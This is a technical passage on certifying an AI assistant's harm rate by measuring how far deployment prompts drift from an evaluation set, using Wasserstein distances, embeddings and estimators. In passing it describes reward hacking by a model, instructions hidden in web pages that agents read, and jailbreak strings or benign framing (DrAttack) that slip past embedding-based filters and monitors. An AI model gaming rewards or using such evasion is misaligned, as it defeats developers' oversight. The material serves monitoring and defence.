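A certification bounds the number of harmful replies per prompt, per conversation or per task, and the monitor has to compare the same unit. Kaur shows how easily units get mixed up with the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports failures on 4 of 328 prompts, although the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, but the card doesn't give how many responses failed, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response. In red-teaming, Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each probe to the last reply, because the probes are not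 independent.

Single prompts are the simplest unit, but many make sense only in context. "Now do the same for the second one" may be harmless or dangerous, depending on what came before. If the unit omits something that affects the reply, a change in the omitted part acts as a conditional shift, and the distance between recorded inputs may not change.

Williams and colleagues sample conversation prefixes, each consisting of everything up to and including a given user message. They pick user messages uniformly at random, so a conversation with 20 user messages is 20 times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. This suits measuring a rate per reply, but measuring a rate per conversation would require picking conversations instead.

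A prefix also contains the earlier model's replies, so a new model changes the distribution of prefixes even if users behave as before. To measure this effect, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue prefixes from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. In the worst category, the rates from the two sets of prefixes differed by a factor of about 2.5. For the hypothetical assistant, a factor of 2.5 would raise the rate from 0.4% to 1%.

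Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, including tools that behave differently when the test calls them again. The worst case was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the score that a model receives in training) that appeared with GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

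For an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, the unit should be the whole context, which consists of instructions, user messages, and the web pages, files and command results that its tools return. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and a monitor that embeds only user messages would not detect them. Whole contexts are harder to compare, however, because they can be far longer than an encoder accepts and they depend on the state of outside systems. One workable compromise is to embed user messages and tool outputs separately and compute a distance for each.

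### The length of the window and how to sample it

A longer window contains more inputs, so its estimate is less noisy, but it dilutes short events. If a fraction a of the window's inputs comes from a new distribution Q and the rest still follows P, the window's distance from P is a · W1(P, Q). The role-play surge had a W1 of 0.6. If it lasts one day, the distance is 0.6 over a daily window, 0.086 over a weekly one and 0.02 over a 30-day one.

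With L = 0.0144 and a radius of 0.24, only the daily window would raise an alarm. The harm rate is 1.27% on the day of the surge but only about 0.52% over the week. The developer needs daily windows if the certification's 1% limit applies to every day, but if it applies to the weekly average, the weekly window correctly raises no alarm.

Traffic also has cycles, such as weekends and school terms. Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from a long historical period, partly to reduce the effect of seasonal changes, but later found signs that the most recent data might have been better. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although system prompts also changed during this period, which confounds the comparison. A full week is a sensible minimum window for routine monitoring because it covers weekdays and weekends. Shorter windows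 can run alongside it to catch sudden attacks.

The window should pass through the same filters as the evaluation set. If the evaluation set excludes prompts with attachments and the window includes them, the distance will reflect the filter. Removing duplicates can also make the distance misleading. Kaur removed them from the LMSYS queries, which is reasonable for describing a corpus. But if 2% of users paste the same jailbreak from a forum, a window of 10,000 prompts contains 200 copies, and deduplication would reduce them to one even though all 200 count toward the harm rate.

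Messages from one conversation resemble each other, so 10,000 messages from 1,000 conversations contain less information than 10,000 unrelated ones. The usual correction when estimating a rate is to divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 messages contain about as much information as 5,300 unrelated ones. Drawing the window's messages at random from a much larger log mostly avoids the problem.

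### Features, embeddings and classifier scores

Length, language and word counts are quick to compute and easy to interpret. In Kaur's comparison, word counts separated benchmarks from user queries almost as clearly as a neural encoder did, so they may be enough to detect large differences. Word counts do poorly with paraphrases, which can share few words with the original.

Sentence embeddings handle paraphrases better but respond mostly to topic. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that classifies prompts by their embeddings from an encoder called BGE. When an attacker appends a meaningless string to a harmful request, the embedding still mostly reflects the request. This helps the filter, which only has to recognise the harmful topic, but it is a problem for a certified radius. A string that makes the assistant comply while barely changing the embedding requires a larger L, as the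 odd string in the previous section did.

Benign framing causes the opposite problem. Prompts from the DrAttack attack wrap a harmful request in innocent language, and their embeddings fall between the harmful and benign clusters. The filter gave these prompts an average harm probability of only 0.05.

The filter's score could be the representation. Each prompt then becomes one number between 0 and 1, and W1 is easy to compute by sorting the scores. If the score equalled the true chance of harm, L would be 1 and the certified radius would equal the margin, 0.0035. No classifier is that accurate, and the errors matter most for new attacks. An influx of prompts that score 0.05, like those from DrAttack, would hardly change the distribution of scores. A developer who monitors the score should therefore also monitor embeddings.

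A monitor can also embed the model's replies. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) do this in *SAHOO* for a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. They compute W1 between the embeddings of its original and recent responses, and combine it with measures of changes in meaning, vocabulary and format. A distance between replies can reveal some conditional shifts that a distance between inputs can't. But it also rises when users ask about different things, so it can only supplement the input distance.

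### Structured descriptors when nobody may read the prompts

Privacy rules can prevent a developer from exporting prompts or storing them for later comparison. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxyDrift, a system that Microsoft runs in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. Inside the protected environment, a language model describes each interaction along 17 dimensions, such as the user's intent, subject area, formality and urgency. Software adds four more that it can determine directly, such as length and language, and only the resulting descriptors leave the environment.

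For each dimension, ProxyDrift compares the share of each value in production with its share in the evaluation set. Levit and colleagues considered the Wasserstein distance but chose the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that ranges from 0 to 1, because they wanted a measure that reacts strongly when a category is common in production but missing from the evaluation set. Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores how far apart the categories are. If the requested length of a document can be brief, moderate, detailed or extensive, and these values are evenly spaced, W1 would count a move from brief to extensive as three times a move from brief to moderate.

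The raw distance d is hard to interpret, so ProxyDrift turns it into an alignment score:

alignment = max(0, 1 − d / average d after random shuffling)

The shuffling randomly reassigns the evaluation set's shares among the categories 50,000 times. Identical distributions score 1, and an evaluation set no closer to production than a random reassignment scores 0. The overall score averages the scores for each dimension, giving less weight to dimensions that overlap with others. The score does not show whether a difference exceeds sampling noise, because the shuffling changes which category has which share and does not draw new samples.

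Levit and colleagues used a week of production traffic in April 2026 as the reference for requests to create Excel files. Against that reference, the test set that Microsoft staff had assembled by hand over the years scored 0.284, and a synthetic set of about 1,000 descriptor profiles, sampled to match production, scored 0.917. When a language model graded the product's answers from 1 to 5, average accuracy was 4.29 on the hand-assembled set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. An unrepresentative evaluation set can make a product look better than it is, as the hand-assembled set did, or worse, as a set of jailbreaks usually would.

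The descriptors are reliable only if their definitions are clear. Levit and colleagues tested the definitions by having a model write queries from 450 descriptor profiles and then classifying the queries to recover the profiles. The average mismatch between original and recovered profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.282. It fell to 0.158 after they merged values that the classifier confused and rewrote unclear definitions.

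A more serious gap for a safety certification is that none of the 21 dimensions records whether a request is harmful. A surge in jailbreaks phrased like ordinary office requests could leave every share almost unchanged. A developer who adopts the approach would need to add dimensions for harm categories and attack techniques.

### Texts as clouds of token states

Most sentence encoders compress a text into one vector, often by averaging its token vectors. Two texts with the same average then look identical. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) keep all the token vectors. They developed the method to measure how closely generated text matches real text, but it applies to any two collections of texts.

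1. A fixed language model processes a text and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each token. The text becomes a cloud of points.
2. Projecting the cloud onto a random direction gives one number per token, and SOL sorts these numbers.
3. A random set of weights that varies smoothly along the sorted order combines them into a single number for the text.
4. Each collection of texts is now a list of numbers, and sorting the two lists gives the W2 distance between them. SOL repeats this for many random directions and weights and takes the root of the average squared distance, scaled for the dimension of the vectors.

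Kornhardt and colleagues call this a double-sliced distance because it slices twice. If all weights in step 3 were equal, the method would compare only the averages of the token vectors.

In one test, they replaced a growing share of a collection of web texts with copies of a single text. Two standard measures did not detect the loss of variety. The average variety of words within each text stayed constant, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the texts, improved from 14.1 to 8.9. SOL, however, rose sharply. A large number of copied jailbreaks in a deployment window would look similar.

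In another test, the reference was an even mixture of world news and sports articles. SOL rose steadily as sports articles were removed, and also as business and technology articles were added. Two samples of real web text were 2.07 apart, while real text and a language model's output were 22.2 apart. The distance of 2.07 serves as a null baseline, which Kaur's figures lack.

SOL is also sensitive to small edits. Shuffling 1% of the words raised the squared distance by 46% with the hidden states of GPT-2 Large, but only by 2% to 6% with three sentence encoders. Kornhardt and colleagues count this in favour of language models as encoders. In safety monitoring, this sensitivity helps the distance pick up odd strings and unusual formatting, but it also makes the distance respond more to typos and harmless changes in style.

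The encoder also affects how well the distance detects changes at different positions in a text. In GPT-2, each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an edit affects fewer states the later it comes. When Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled a fifth of the tokens in the first 5% of each text, the distance rose from 0.224 to 0.340. The same change in the last 5% raised it only to 0.226. Many jailbreaks consist of a string at the end of a prompt, where this encoder is least sensitive. With Dream, a model whose hidden states depend on the whole text, the distance rose from 2.49 to 4.50 for changes at the start and to 4.62 for changes at the end. Dream or a similar model is therefore the better choice for prompts.

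The estimates became stable at about 5,000 texts per collection, with 1,024 random directions and 1,024 sets of weights (8,192 of each for Dream, whose vectors are longer). For 5,000 texts, computing the hidden states on one graphics card took 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large and 376 seconds with Dream. Computing the distance took about another second with 1,024 of each. The method is therefore fast enough for a daily check. The hypothetical developer has only 3,000 evaluation prompts, however, and will probably get noisier estimates. Kornhardt and colleagues tested SOL on web pages and news, so its value for user prompts and safety is still unknown.

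### The ground distance and the frozen encoder

With one vector per input, the usual candidates for the ground distance are the straight-line (Euclidean) distance and the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the vectors, which may reflect little more than the length of the text. Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes the same information, and the two distances then have a simple relation:

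1 − cos(x, y) = ½ · ‖x − y‖²

For unit-length embeddings, Euclidean and cosine distance rank pairs of prompts identically but lead to different transport costs. W1 computed with cosine distance is half the square of W2 computed with Euclidean distance, so it gives extra weight to long moves. It is also not a true metric, because cosine distance violates the triangle inequality. For three vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.29 for each 45-degree step, and the two steps add up to less than the direct distance of 1.

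A developer who wants to use the L · W1 bound for the certified radius should scale the vectors to length 1 and use Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance. Suppose the chance of harm could change by at most L per unit of cosine distance. Dividing the path between two prompts into n equal steps reduces the cosine distance of each step by a factor of roughly n², so the total over all the steps shrinks towards zero as n grows. The chance of harm would then have to be the same at both ends. Real prompts do not fill the whole space, so the conclusion is not quite that strict in practice, but L becomes very large wherever prompts are close together.

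The chosen encoder must stay frozen for as long as the certification is in force. A new version changes every vector, so W1 between old and new embeddings of the same prompts can be large. Distances from different encoders aren't comparable either. In the shuffling test above, the null distance on the same texts was 0.224 with GPT-2 Large and 2.49 with Dream. The tokenizer, the length at which the encoder truncates inputs and the scaling of the vectors must also stay fixed. The same applies to the language model that assigns ProxyDrift's descriptors, and to the assistant itself if the monitor uses its hidden states.

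Providers of hosted encoders sometimes retire old versions, so the developer should keep the evaluation prompts as well as their vectors. It can then embed the prompts with the new encoder, recompute the null distance and set a new threshold.

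## Computing the distance from samples

The developer now has two lists of vectors, one for the 3,000 evaluation prompts and one for the prompts in the deployment window. The simplest estimate of W1 is the plug-in estimate, which treats the two samples as if they were the distributions themselves and computes the distance between them.

### Exact computation

If each prompt has a single number, such as a filter's score, the developer can pair the sorted values, as in the first section's small example. An equivalent formula also covers samples of different sizes:

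W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

F(t) and G(t) are the shares of the two samples at or below t. Suppose the evaluation scores are 0.1 and 0.5 and the recent scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The shares differ by 1/6 between 0.1 and 0.5, and by 1/3 between 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying each difference by the length of its interval and adding the results gives W1 = 0.4/6 + 0.4/3 = 0.2. The calculation requires sorting the scores, which takes about n log n steps for n values and is fast even for millions of prompts.

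Vectors with several coordinates have no such order. The developer has to compute the distance d_ij between every evaluation prompt i and every recent prompt j, then solve a linear program for the transport plan T:

minimise Σ T_ij · d_ij, with T_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j T_ij = 1/n and Σ_i T_ij = 1/m

Here n and m are the sizes of the two samples. If they are equal, some optimal plan pairs each evaluation prompt with exactly one recent prompt, as Chewi and colleagues explain. The task is then an assignment problem, a search for the cheapest one-to-one pairing. Matching the closest prompts first doesn't solve it, as this invented example shows:

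| | Recent prompt C | Recent prompt D |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation prompt A | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Evaluation prompt B | 0.5 | 1.2 |

A and C are closest, but pairing them leaves B with D, for an average distance of 0.8. Pairing A with D and B with C lowers the average to 0.65, which is W1. Panaretos and Zemel (2018) point out in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* that any valid plan gives an upper bound on the distance, so the 0.8 from the worse pairing is still useful as a bound.

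Exact algorithms need roughly n³ steps for samples of size n. *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* (Papp and Sherlock, 2022) used exact solvers for samples of up to 1,000. With cubic growth, samples of 3,000 take 27 times as long as samples of 1,000, and samples of 10,000 take 1,000 times as long. Memory use also grows quickly. The 30 million pairwise distances between 3,000 evaluation prompts and 10,000 recent ones take up 240 megabytes at 8 bytes each. A developer who finds this too slow can draw 3,000 of the recent prompts at random and solve the assignment problem between the two equal-sized samples.

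### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Let P̂ and Q̂ be the two samples and E the average over repeated sampling. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, applied to the samples, gives a proof in two lines:

W1(P̂, Q̂) = max over φ with Lip(φ) ≤ 1 of [mean of φ in Q̂ − mean of φ in P̂]

E[W1(P̂, Q̂)] ≥ max over φ with Lip(φ) ≤ 1 of E[mean of φ in Q̂ − mean of φ in P̂] = W1(P, Q)

If a function is chosen before the samples are drawn, the gap between its sample means equals, on average, the gap between its true means. But the maximum in the first line is taken after the draw, so chance differences between the samples can also raise its average. Papp and Sherlock prove the same inequality for the square of W2 and note that it extends to other transport costs.

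When nothing has changed, the true distance is zero, so the null distance is entirely due to this bias. In the role-play example, the two kinds of prompt are 2 units apart, so W1 is twice the difference between the role-play shares. If the true share is 10% for both samples, the observed shares in 3,000 evaluation prompts and 10,000 recent prompts still differ by about 0.5 percentage points on average by chance, which makes the null distance about 0.010. It is usually much larger for real embeddings, as the next section explains.

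The null distance shrinks as the sample sizes grow. Averaging the estimates from ten batches of 1,000 prompts reduces the random error, but the average is still too high by the amount typical of a single batch.

### Subtracting the null distance

The developer can measure the null distance by splitting the evaluation set at random into halves A and B of 1,500 prompts each, and drawing a sample C of 1,500 prompts from the window. The corrected estimate is

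W1(C, A) − W1(B, A)

On average, this difference is at most the true distance, W1(P, Q). By the triangle inequality, the difference is never more than W1(B, C). The average of the difference doesn't depend on whether B and C are drawn independently of each other, so for the proof we can draw them as pairs from the optimal coupling of P and Q. The average of W1(B, C) is then at most W1(P, Q). Papp and Sherlock give this argument for W2, and it also works for W1.

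All three samples must be the same size. If the developer compared C with all 3,000 evaluation prompts but computed the null distance between the two halves, it would subtract too much and could miss a shift.

Suppose that W1(C, A) is 0.50 and the null distance, W1(B, A), is 0.40. Apart from random error, the true distance lies between 0.10 and 0.50. For L = 0.05, the certified radius is 0.07, so the lower bound is high enough to raise an alarm. If the null distance were 0.45, the lower bound would be 0.05, and the developer could neither raise an alarm nor confirm that the inputs were within the radius.

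The lower bound can be far below the true distance. Papp and Sherlock tested it on Gaussian distributions that differed only in spread, with 1,000 points per sample. The squared bound was 14% to 69% below the true squared distance in 10 dimensions and 37% to 71% below it in 100. The gap was largest for the most similar distributions, which are also the hardest case for a monitor.

Papp and Sherlock also found a condition under which a corrected estimate is an upper bound on average. The developer subtracts squared W2 distances instead, and the window has to be more spread out than the evaluation set, meaning that the optimal map from the window to the evaluation set never moves two points further apart. An upper bound on W2 would also be an upper bound on W1. Deployment traffic may well be more varied than the evaluation set, but they expect that users of the method typically can't verify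 the condition. For some pairs of distributions, the condition fails whichever one is mapped to the other. In their example, one distribution has variance 1 along both axes, and the other has variances of 2 and 1/4. The true squared distance is 0.42, but with one point per sample the corrected estimate averages 0.25 or −0.25, depending on which distribution supplies the null distance.

### Sinkhorn's algorithm

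For large samples, a common shortcut is to add a term that rewards plans for spreading mass over many destinations. The regularised problem is

OT_ε(P, Q) = min over plans T of Σ T_ij · d_ij + ε · Σ T_ij · log T_ij

The second sum is the negative of the plan's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads mass, and ε sets its weight. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, explain that this problem has exactly one solution, and that it has the form T_ij = u_i · K_ij · v_j with K_ij = exp(−d_ij/ε). Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors u and v by correcting the row sums and the column sums in turn:

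1. Set every v_j to 1.
2. Set u_i = (1/n) / Σ_j K_ij · v_j, so that each evaluation prompt sends out exactly its own mass.
3. Set v_j = (1/m) / Σ_i K_ij · u_i, so that each recent prompt receives exactly its own mass.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither changes u or v noticeably.

Each round takes about 2nm multiplications, or 60 million for 3,000 and 10,000 prompts. Graphics cards handle such operations well.

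For example, if two identical samples each have one prompt at 0 and one at 1, and ε is 0.5, then K is 1 for a prompt that stays in place and 0.135 for one that moves. The first round gives u = 0.44 for both prompts and leaves v at 1, so the algorithm has already converged. The plan moves 6% of the mass in each direction, for a total transport cost of 0.12, although the true distance is zero.

The finished plan is a valid coupling, so its transport cost Σ T_ij · d_ij is never below the exact plug-in estimate. The excess is at most ε times the natural logarithm of the smaller sample size. For 3,000 prompts the logarithm is about 8, so ε = 0.001 keeps the excess to at most about 0.008. Such a small ε requires many more rounds, and exp(−1/0.001) is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so the software has to work with logarithms. If the software stops early, the row sums may be wrong,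 and the cost may not be an upper bound.

Some software returns the minimum of the whole objective instead, including the entropy term. That number is never above the plug-in estimate and can be negative. In the example it is −0.41. The debiased Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting what each sample scores against itself:

S_ε(P, Q) = OT_ε(P, Q) − ½ · OT_ε(P, P) − ½ · OT_ε(Q, Q)

For the two identical samples it is −0.41 + 0.205 + 0.205 = 0. With a ground distance as the cost, S_ε never exceeds W1 between the same two distributions. It approaches W1 as ε goes to zero. Ramdas and colleagues show that at the other extreme, where the plan spreads each prompt's mass evenly over all recent prompts, twice this combination is the energy distance:

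2 · (average distance between the samples) − (average distance within P) − (average distance within Q)

"Debiased" refers only to the bias that the entropy term introduces. Two different samples from the same distribution still have a positive divergence, so the developer also needs a null distance for S_ε. The S_ε computed from samples is at most the plug-in estimate, but it may be above or below the true W1.

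### Sliced and max-sliced distances

Projecting the vectors onto a line reduces the problem to one dimension, where sorting is enough. For the sliced distance, the developer takes the dot product of every vector with a unit vector in a random direction, computes the one-dimensional W1 between the two lists of results, and averages over several hundred directions. Each direction takes about dn + n log n steps for n vectors with d coordinates. Quadrupling the number of directions halves the error from sampling them.

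The sliced distance never exceeds W1, because projection can't lengthen a move. In 384 dimensions, projection onto a random direction shortens a move to 4.1% of its length on average, so the average move in the optimal plan shrinks from W1 to 0.041 · W1. Sorting the projected points gives a plan whose average move is at least as short. The sliced distance is therefore at most 0.041 · W1, and dividing it by 0.041 still gives a lower bound on W1.

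This conversion can change the test's result. Suppose the certified radius is 0.07 and the sliced distance between 3,000 evaluation prompts and 3,000 recent ones is 0.005. For unit-length vectors spread evenly in all directions, the null distance would be about 0.0017. Subtracting it leaves 0.0033, and dividing by 0.041 gives a W1 of at least 0.08, apart from random error. The inputs have therefore left the certified radius, even though the unconverted distance is well below 0.07.

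A small sliced distance cannot show that inputs are still within the radius, because W1 can be large even when the sliced distance is close to its null distance. This can happen when prompts move in many directions at once and the changes nearly cancel out in each projection. Nietert, Goldfeld and Kato (2021), in *Smooth p-Wasserstein Distance*, note that comparisons between the sliced and standard distances typically require bounded data and constants that depend on the number of dimensions.

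The max-sliced distance uses the single direction in which the samples differ most. In the role-play example, that direction runs from the role-play prompts to the others. The covariate shift's W1 along this direction is the full 0.6, while the sliced distance in 384 dimensions is only 0.024. The developer can also read the prompts furthest along this direction to help diagnose the shift.

Finding the best direction is hard, but the distance along an imperfect one is still a lower bound on the distance between the samples. The greater risk is choosing a direction that only fits noise. The developer can avoid this by choosing the direction on one half of the data and measuring the distance on the other half. The estimate then has only the upward bias of a single one-dimensional comparison.

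Adding Gaussian noise to both distributions before comparing them gives another lower bound on W1. Nietert and colleagues prove that noise with standard deviation σ reduces W1 by at most 2σ√(d + 4). In 384 dimensions this is about 39σ, so σ must be at most 0.00025 to keep the reduction below 0.01. Noise this small barely smooths out the gaps between sampled prompts, so the estimate is biased upward almost as much as it is without noise.

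### The Gaussian formula behind Fréchet scores

For two Gaussian distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, there is a closed formula for W2:

W2² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½]

For two one-dimensional Gaussians, W2² is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. With means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 5, W2² is 9 + 16 = 25, so W2 is 5.

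The Fréchet Inception Distance uses this formula to evaluate image generators. Researchers compute the mean and covariance of a neural network's features for real and for generated images, then insert them into the formula. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, describes the score as the W2 distance between Gaussians in a learned feature space. A developer can do the same with prompt embeddings. For n embeddings of dimension d, the computation takes about nd² + d³ steps, so it is practical even for a very large window.

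Embeddings are not Gaussian, however. For arbitrary distributions, the Gaussian formula gives a lower bound on W2, as Chewi and colleagues note in an exercise. Since W1 can be smaller than W2, this bound can be above or below W1. For the role-play shift, the formula gives 0.71, while W1 is 0.6 and W2 is 1.10. For an example where the bound is below W1, suppose one distribution puts half its mass on −1 and half on 1, and the other is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their means and variances agree, so the formula gives zero, but W1 is 0.54. A Fréchet score alone therefore can't show whether inputs are inside or outside a certified radius.

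### Confidence intervals

The plug-in estimate varies little from sample to sample. Replacing one of n evaluation prompts changes it by at most D/n, where D is the largest possible ground distance. A standard inequality for such quantities, due to McDiarmid, then gives

Pr(E[W1(P̂, Q̂)] ≥ W1(P̂, Q̂) + t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (D² · (1/n + 1/m)))

The inequality assumes independent prompts and bounds the gap between the estimate and its expected value. That expected value is higher than the true W1 distance, so the estimate plus t is still a valid upper limit on W1.

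The certification depends on two statistical bounds, one on the harm rate and one on the distance. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can use 97.5% for each. The upper bound on the harm rate then rises from 0.65% to 0.70%, which reduces the certified radius in the role-play example from 0.24 to 0.21. With D = 2 and samples of 3,000 and 10,000, t is 0.057. If traffic hasn't changed, the plug-in estimate will be around 0.010, so the upper limit on W1 is about 0.07. This is below 0.21, so the certification still holds. With L = 0.05, the radius would be 0.06, and the estimate would have to be no more than a few thousandths to confirm that the certification holds.

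A lower limit must also allow for random error in the null distance. Papp and Sherlock estimate the variance of the corrected estimate with the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with one observation left out at a time. Their algorithm does this without increasing the order of the running time. They could not show that the corrected estimate is approximately Gaussian, so they suggest intervals from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. At 95% confidence, these are about 2.3 times as wide as Gaussian intervals.

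Sommerfeld and Munk (2016), in *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces*, show that the bootstrap, which many analysts would use instead, can fail however large the samples are. In the bootstrap, analysts draw new samples of the original sizes from the existing ones, with replacement, and use the differences between the new estimates and the original one to gauge the original's error.

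The role-play example shows why. W1 there is twice the absolute difference between two shares, and an absolute value has a kink at zero. If nothing has changed, the true distance is zero, so the plug-in estimate can't be too low. Yet if the observed shares happen to differ by one standard error, nearly half of the bootstrap estimates will be below the original, which wrongly suggests that the original could easily be too low. More data doesn't help, because the chance difference and the sampling noise shrink at the same rate. For the Gaussian formula, *Limit laws of the empirical Wasserstein distance* (2015) finds that the ordinary bootstrap works when the two distributions differ, but that equal distributions require smaller resamples. *Empirical Optimal Transport under Estimated Costs* (2023) links the failure more generally to problems that have several optimal solutions.

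Resampling with replacement also makes the null distance far too low. Two bootstrap samples from the same 3,000 prompts share many prompts, so about 48% of the mass can stay where it is, whereas two fresh samples would share almost no embeddings. A developer who subtracted the bootstrap null distance would therefore get false alarms. Splitting the evaluation set without replacement avoids this problem.

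Sommerfeld and Munk also show that resampling works if each resample contains only k prompts, where k grows with the sample size but becomes a vanishing fraction of it. With k = 100 and 3,000 prompts per sample, a chance difference of one standard error between the original samples is only 18% of the noise in the resamples, so the kink matters much less. Choosing k is difficult. *Estimation and inference for the Wasserstein distance between mixing measures* (2022), which compares topic models, reports that the best k is unknown and that the method did worse in simulations than a bootstrap that uses the derivative of the distance. *Weak Limits of Parameter Estimation in Strongly Identifiable Mixture Models* (2026) likewise notes that the condition on k applies to the limit and doesn't identify the best k for a given sample.

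The developer also has to scale the results from k prompts to n, which requires knowing how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. On a finite set of points, the error of W1 shrinks as 1/√n. In the mixture models of the 2026 paper, the W2 error shrinks only as n^(−1/4). For embeddings, the rate is usually unknown.

The developer can get around this by sorting prompts into a fixed set of clusters and replacing each prompt with its cluster's centre. Sommerfeld and Munk's theory then applies, and the developer can simulate the distribution of the estimate under no change by solving a small linear program for each random draw. Clustering loses some precision, because W1 between the original distributions can differ from the clustered value by up to the sum of the two distributions' average distances from a prompt to its centre.

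### Choosing an estimator

In the table, each sample has n prompts and each vector has d coordinates. The third column compares the result with the true W1, ignoring random error.

| Estimator | Approximate cost | Direction of error | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, for a single number per prompt | n log n | Too high on average | Filter scores, prompt length |
| Exact plug-in estimate | n³ | Too high on average | Confirming that inputs are within the radius |
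| Plug-in estimate minus null distance | 2n³ | Too low on average | Raising an alarm |
| Transport cost of a finished Sinkhorn plan | n² per round | At least as high as the plug-in estimate | Confirming the radius with large samples |
| Debiased Sinkhorn divergence | Three Sinkhorn runs | Either way, but never above the plug-in estimate | Comparing windows with one another |
| Sliced distance minus its null distance, rescaled | dn + n log n per direction | Too low on average | Frequent checks that can raise an alarm |
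| Max-sliced distance, with the direction chosen on separate data and the null distance subtracted | A search over directions | Too low on average | Raising an alarm and finding what changed |
| Gaussian formula | nd² + d³ | Either way | Comparison with published Fréchet scores |

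## Why high-dimensional text embeddings can make the distance uninformative

In the role-play example, all prompts sit at two points, so the null distance is only about 0.010. Real embeddings spread over many dimensions, and their null distance can exceed 1, far above every certified radius calculated so far. Part of the problem is statistical, and collecting more prompts barely reduces it. Embedding networks also place texts on the same topic close together, even when they ask for opposite things, and this problem would remain even with unlimited data.

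### What it costs to halve the error

The plug-in estimate compares two samples, and each sample is some Wasserstein distance from the distribution it was drawn from. Richard Dudley showed in the late 1960s that this error shrinks as n^(−1/d) with sample size n, for distributions with a density on a bounded region of d-dimensional space with d above 2. A sample needs roughly (1/ε)^d points for most of the probability mass to lie within ε of one of them. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as much data, so a developer with 3,000 prompts would need about 3 million at d = 10 and 3 billion at d = 20.

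Fournier and Guillin later proved upper bounds for Wasserstein distances of every order. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, found that the rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension rather than the number of coordinates. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. If 768-dimensional vectors all lie on a curved 10-dimensional surface, the exponent in the rate is −1/10. The error can also fall quickly at first and slowly later. If prompts form a few tight clusters, they behave like a few single points until the error is down to the width of a cluster, after which the structure inside the clusters slows the decrease.

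A more sophisticated estimator does not easily overcome the effect of high dimension. Singh and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, prove that in many settings no method of estimating a distribution beats the raw sample by more than a constant factor, unless the statistician assumes more about the distribution. Estimating the distance between two distributions may be slightly easier. They describe the best rate for that problem as unknown and mention (n log n)^(−1/d) as a possibility. With n = 3,000 prompts and d = 20, the extra logarithm would cut the error by about 10%.

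### Three thousand vectors on a sphere

The rate does not tell us how large the error is to begin with. If two samples of 3,000 vectors are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 768 dimensions, the dot product of two vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√768, or 0.036, so nearly all pairs are close to √2, or 1.41, apart. For a vector in one sample, the largest dot product with any vector in the other is typically about 0.13, so the nearest vector in the other sample is about 1.32 away.

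Transport moves each vector at least as far as its nearest neighbour in the other sample, so the null distance lies between 1.32 and 1.41. The two samples could instead come from orthogonal subspaces, for example if one uses only the first 384 coordinates and the other only the last 384. Every vector in one sample is then 1.41 from every vector in the other, so the plug-in estimate is also 1.41. The estimates for samples from the same distribution and samples from orthogonal subspaces therefore differ by less than 0.1. For L = 0.05, the certified radius is 0.07, about a nineteenth of the null distance.

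Small shifts barely change the estimated distance. If every vector in the window moves by δ in the same direction, the average squared distance under any one-to-one pairing grows by δ², apart from a small chance term. A null distance of a therefore becomes about √(a² + δ²). With a = 1.32 and δ = 0.07, the estimate rises by 0.0019, although the true W1 is 0.07. If the developer subtracts the null distance, the lower bound of 0.0019 is correct but useless for deciding whether the inputs have left the radius.

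The rise may still be detectable. A rough calculation suggests that chance changes the estimate by only 0.0002 or 0.0003 between pairs of samples of this size. The developer can therefore use the distance to detect drift by comparing it with the null distance, even where the size of the distance means nothing.

### How many dimensions real embeddings use

Real embeddings do not fill the sphere. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 texts from English Wikipedia with several encoders. They estimated the intrinsic dimension from the ratio of each text's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For encoders that take a task prompt, the estimates ranged from 11 to 81, although the largest of these encoders produce 4,096-dimensional vectors. The estimate depended heavily on the prompt, and for one encoder,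 SFR-2, it was 16 with instructions for clustering and 81 with instructions for search queries.

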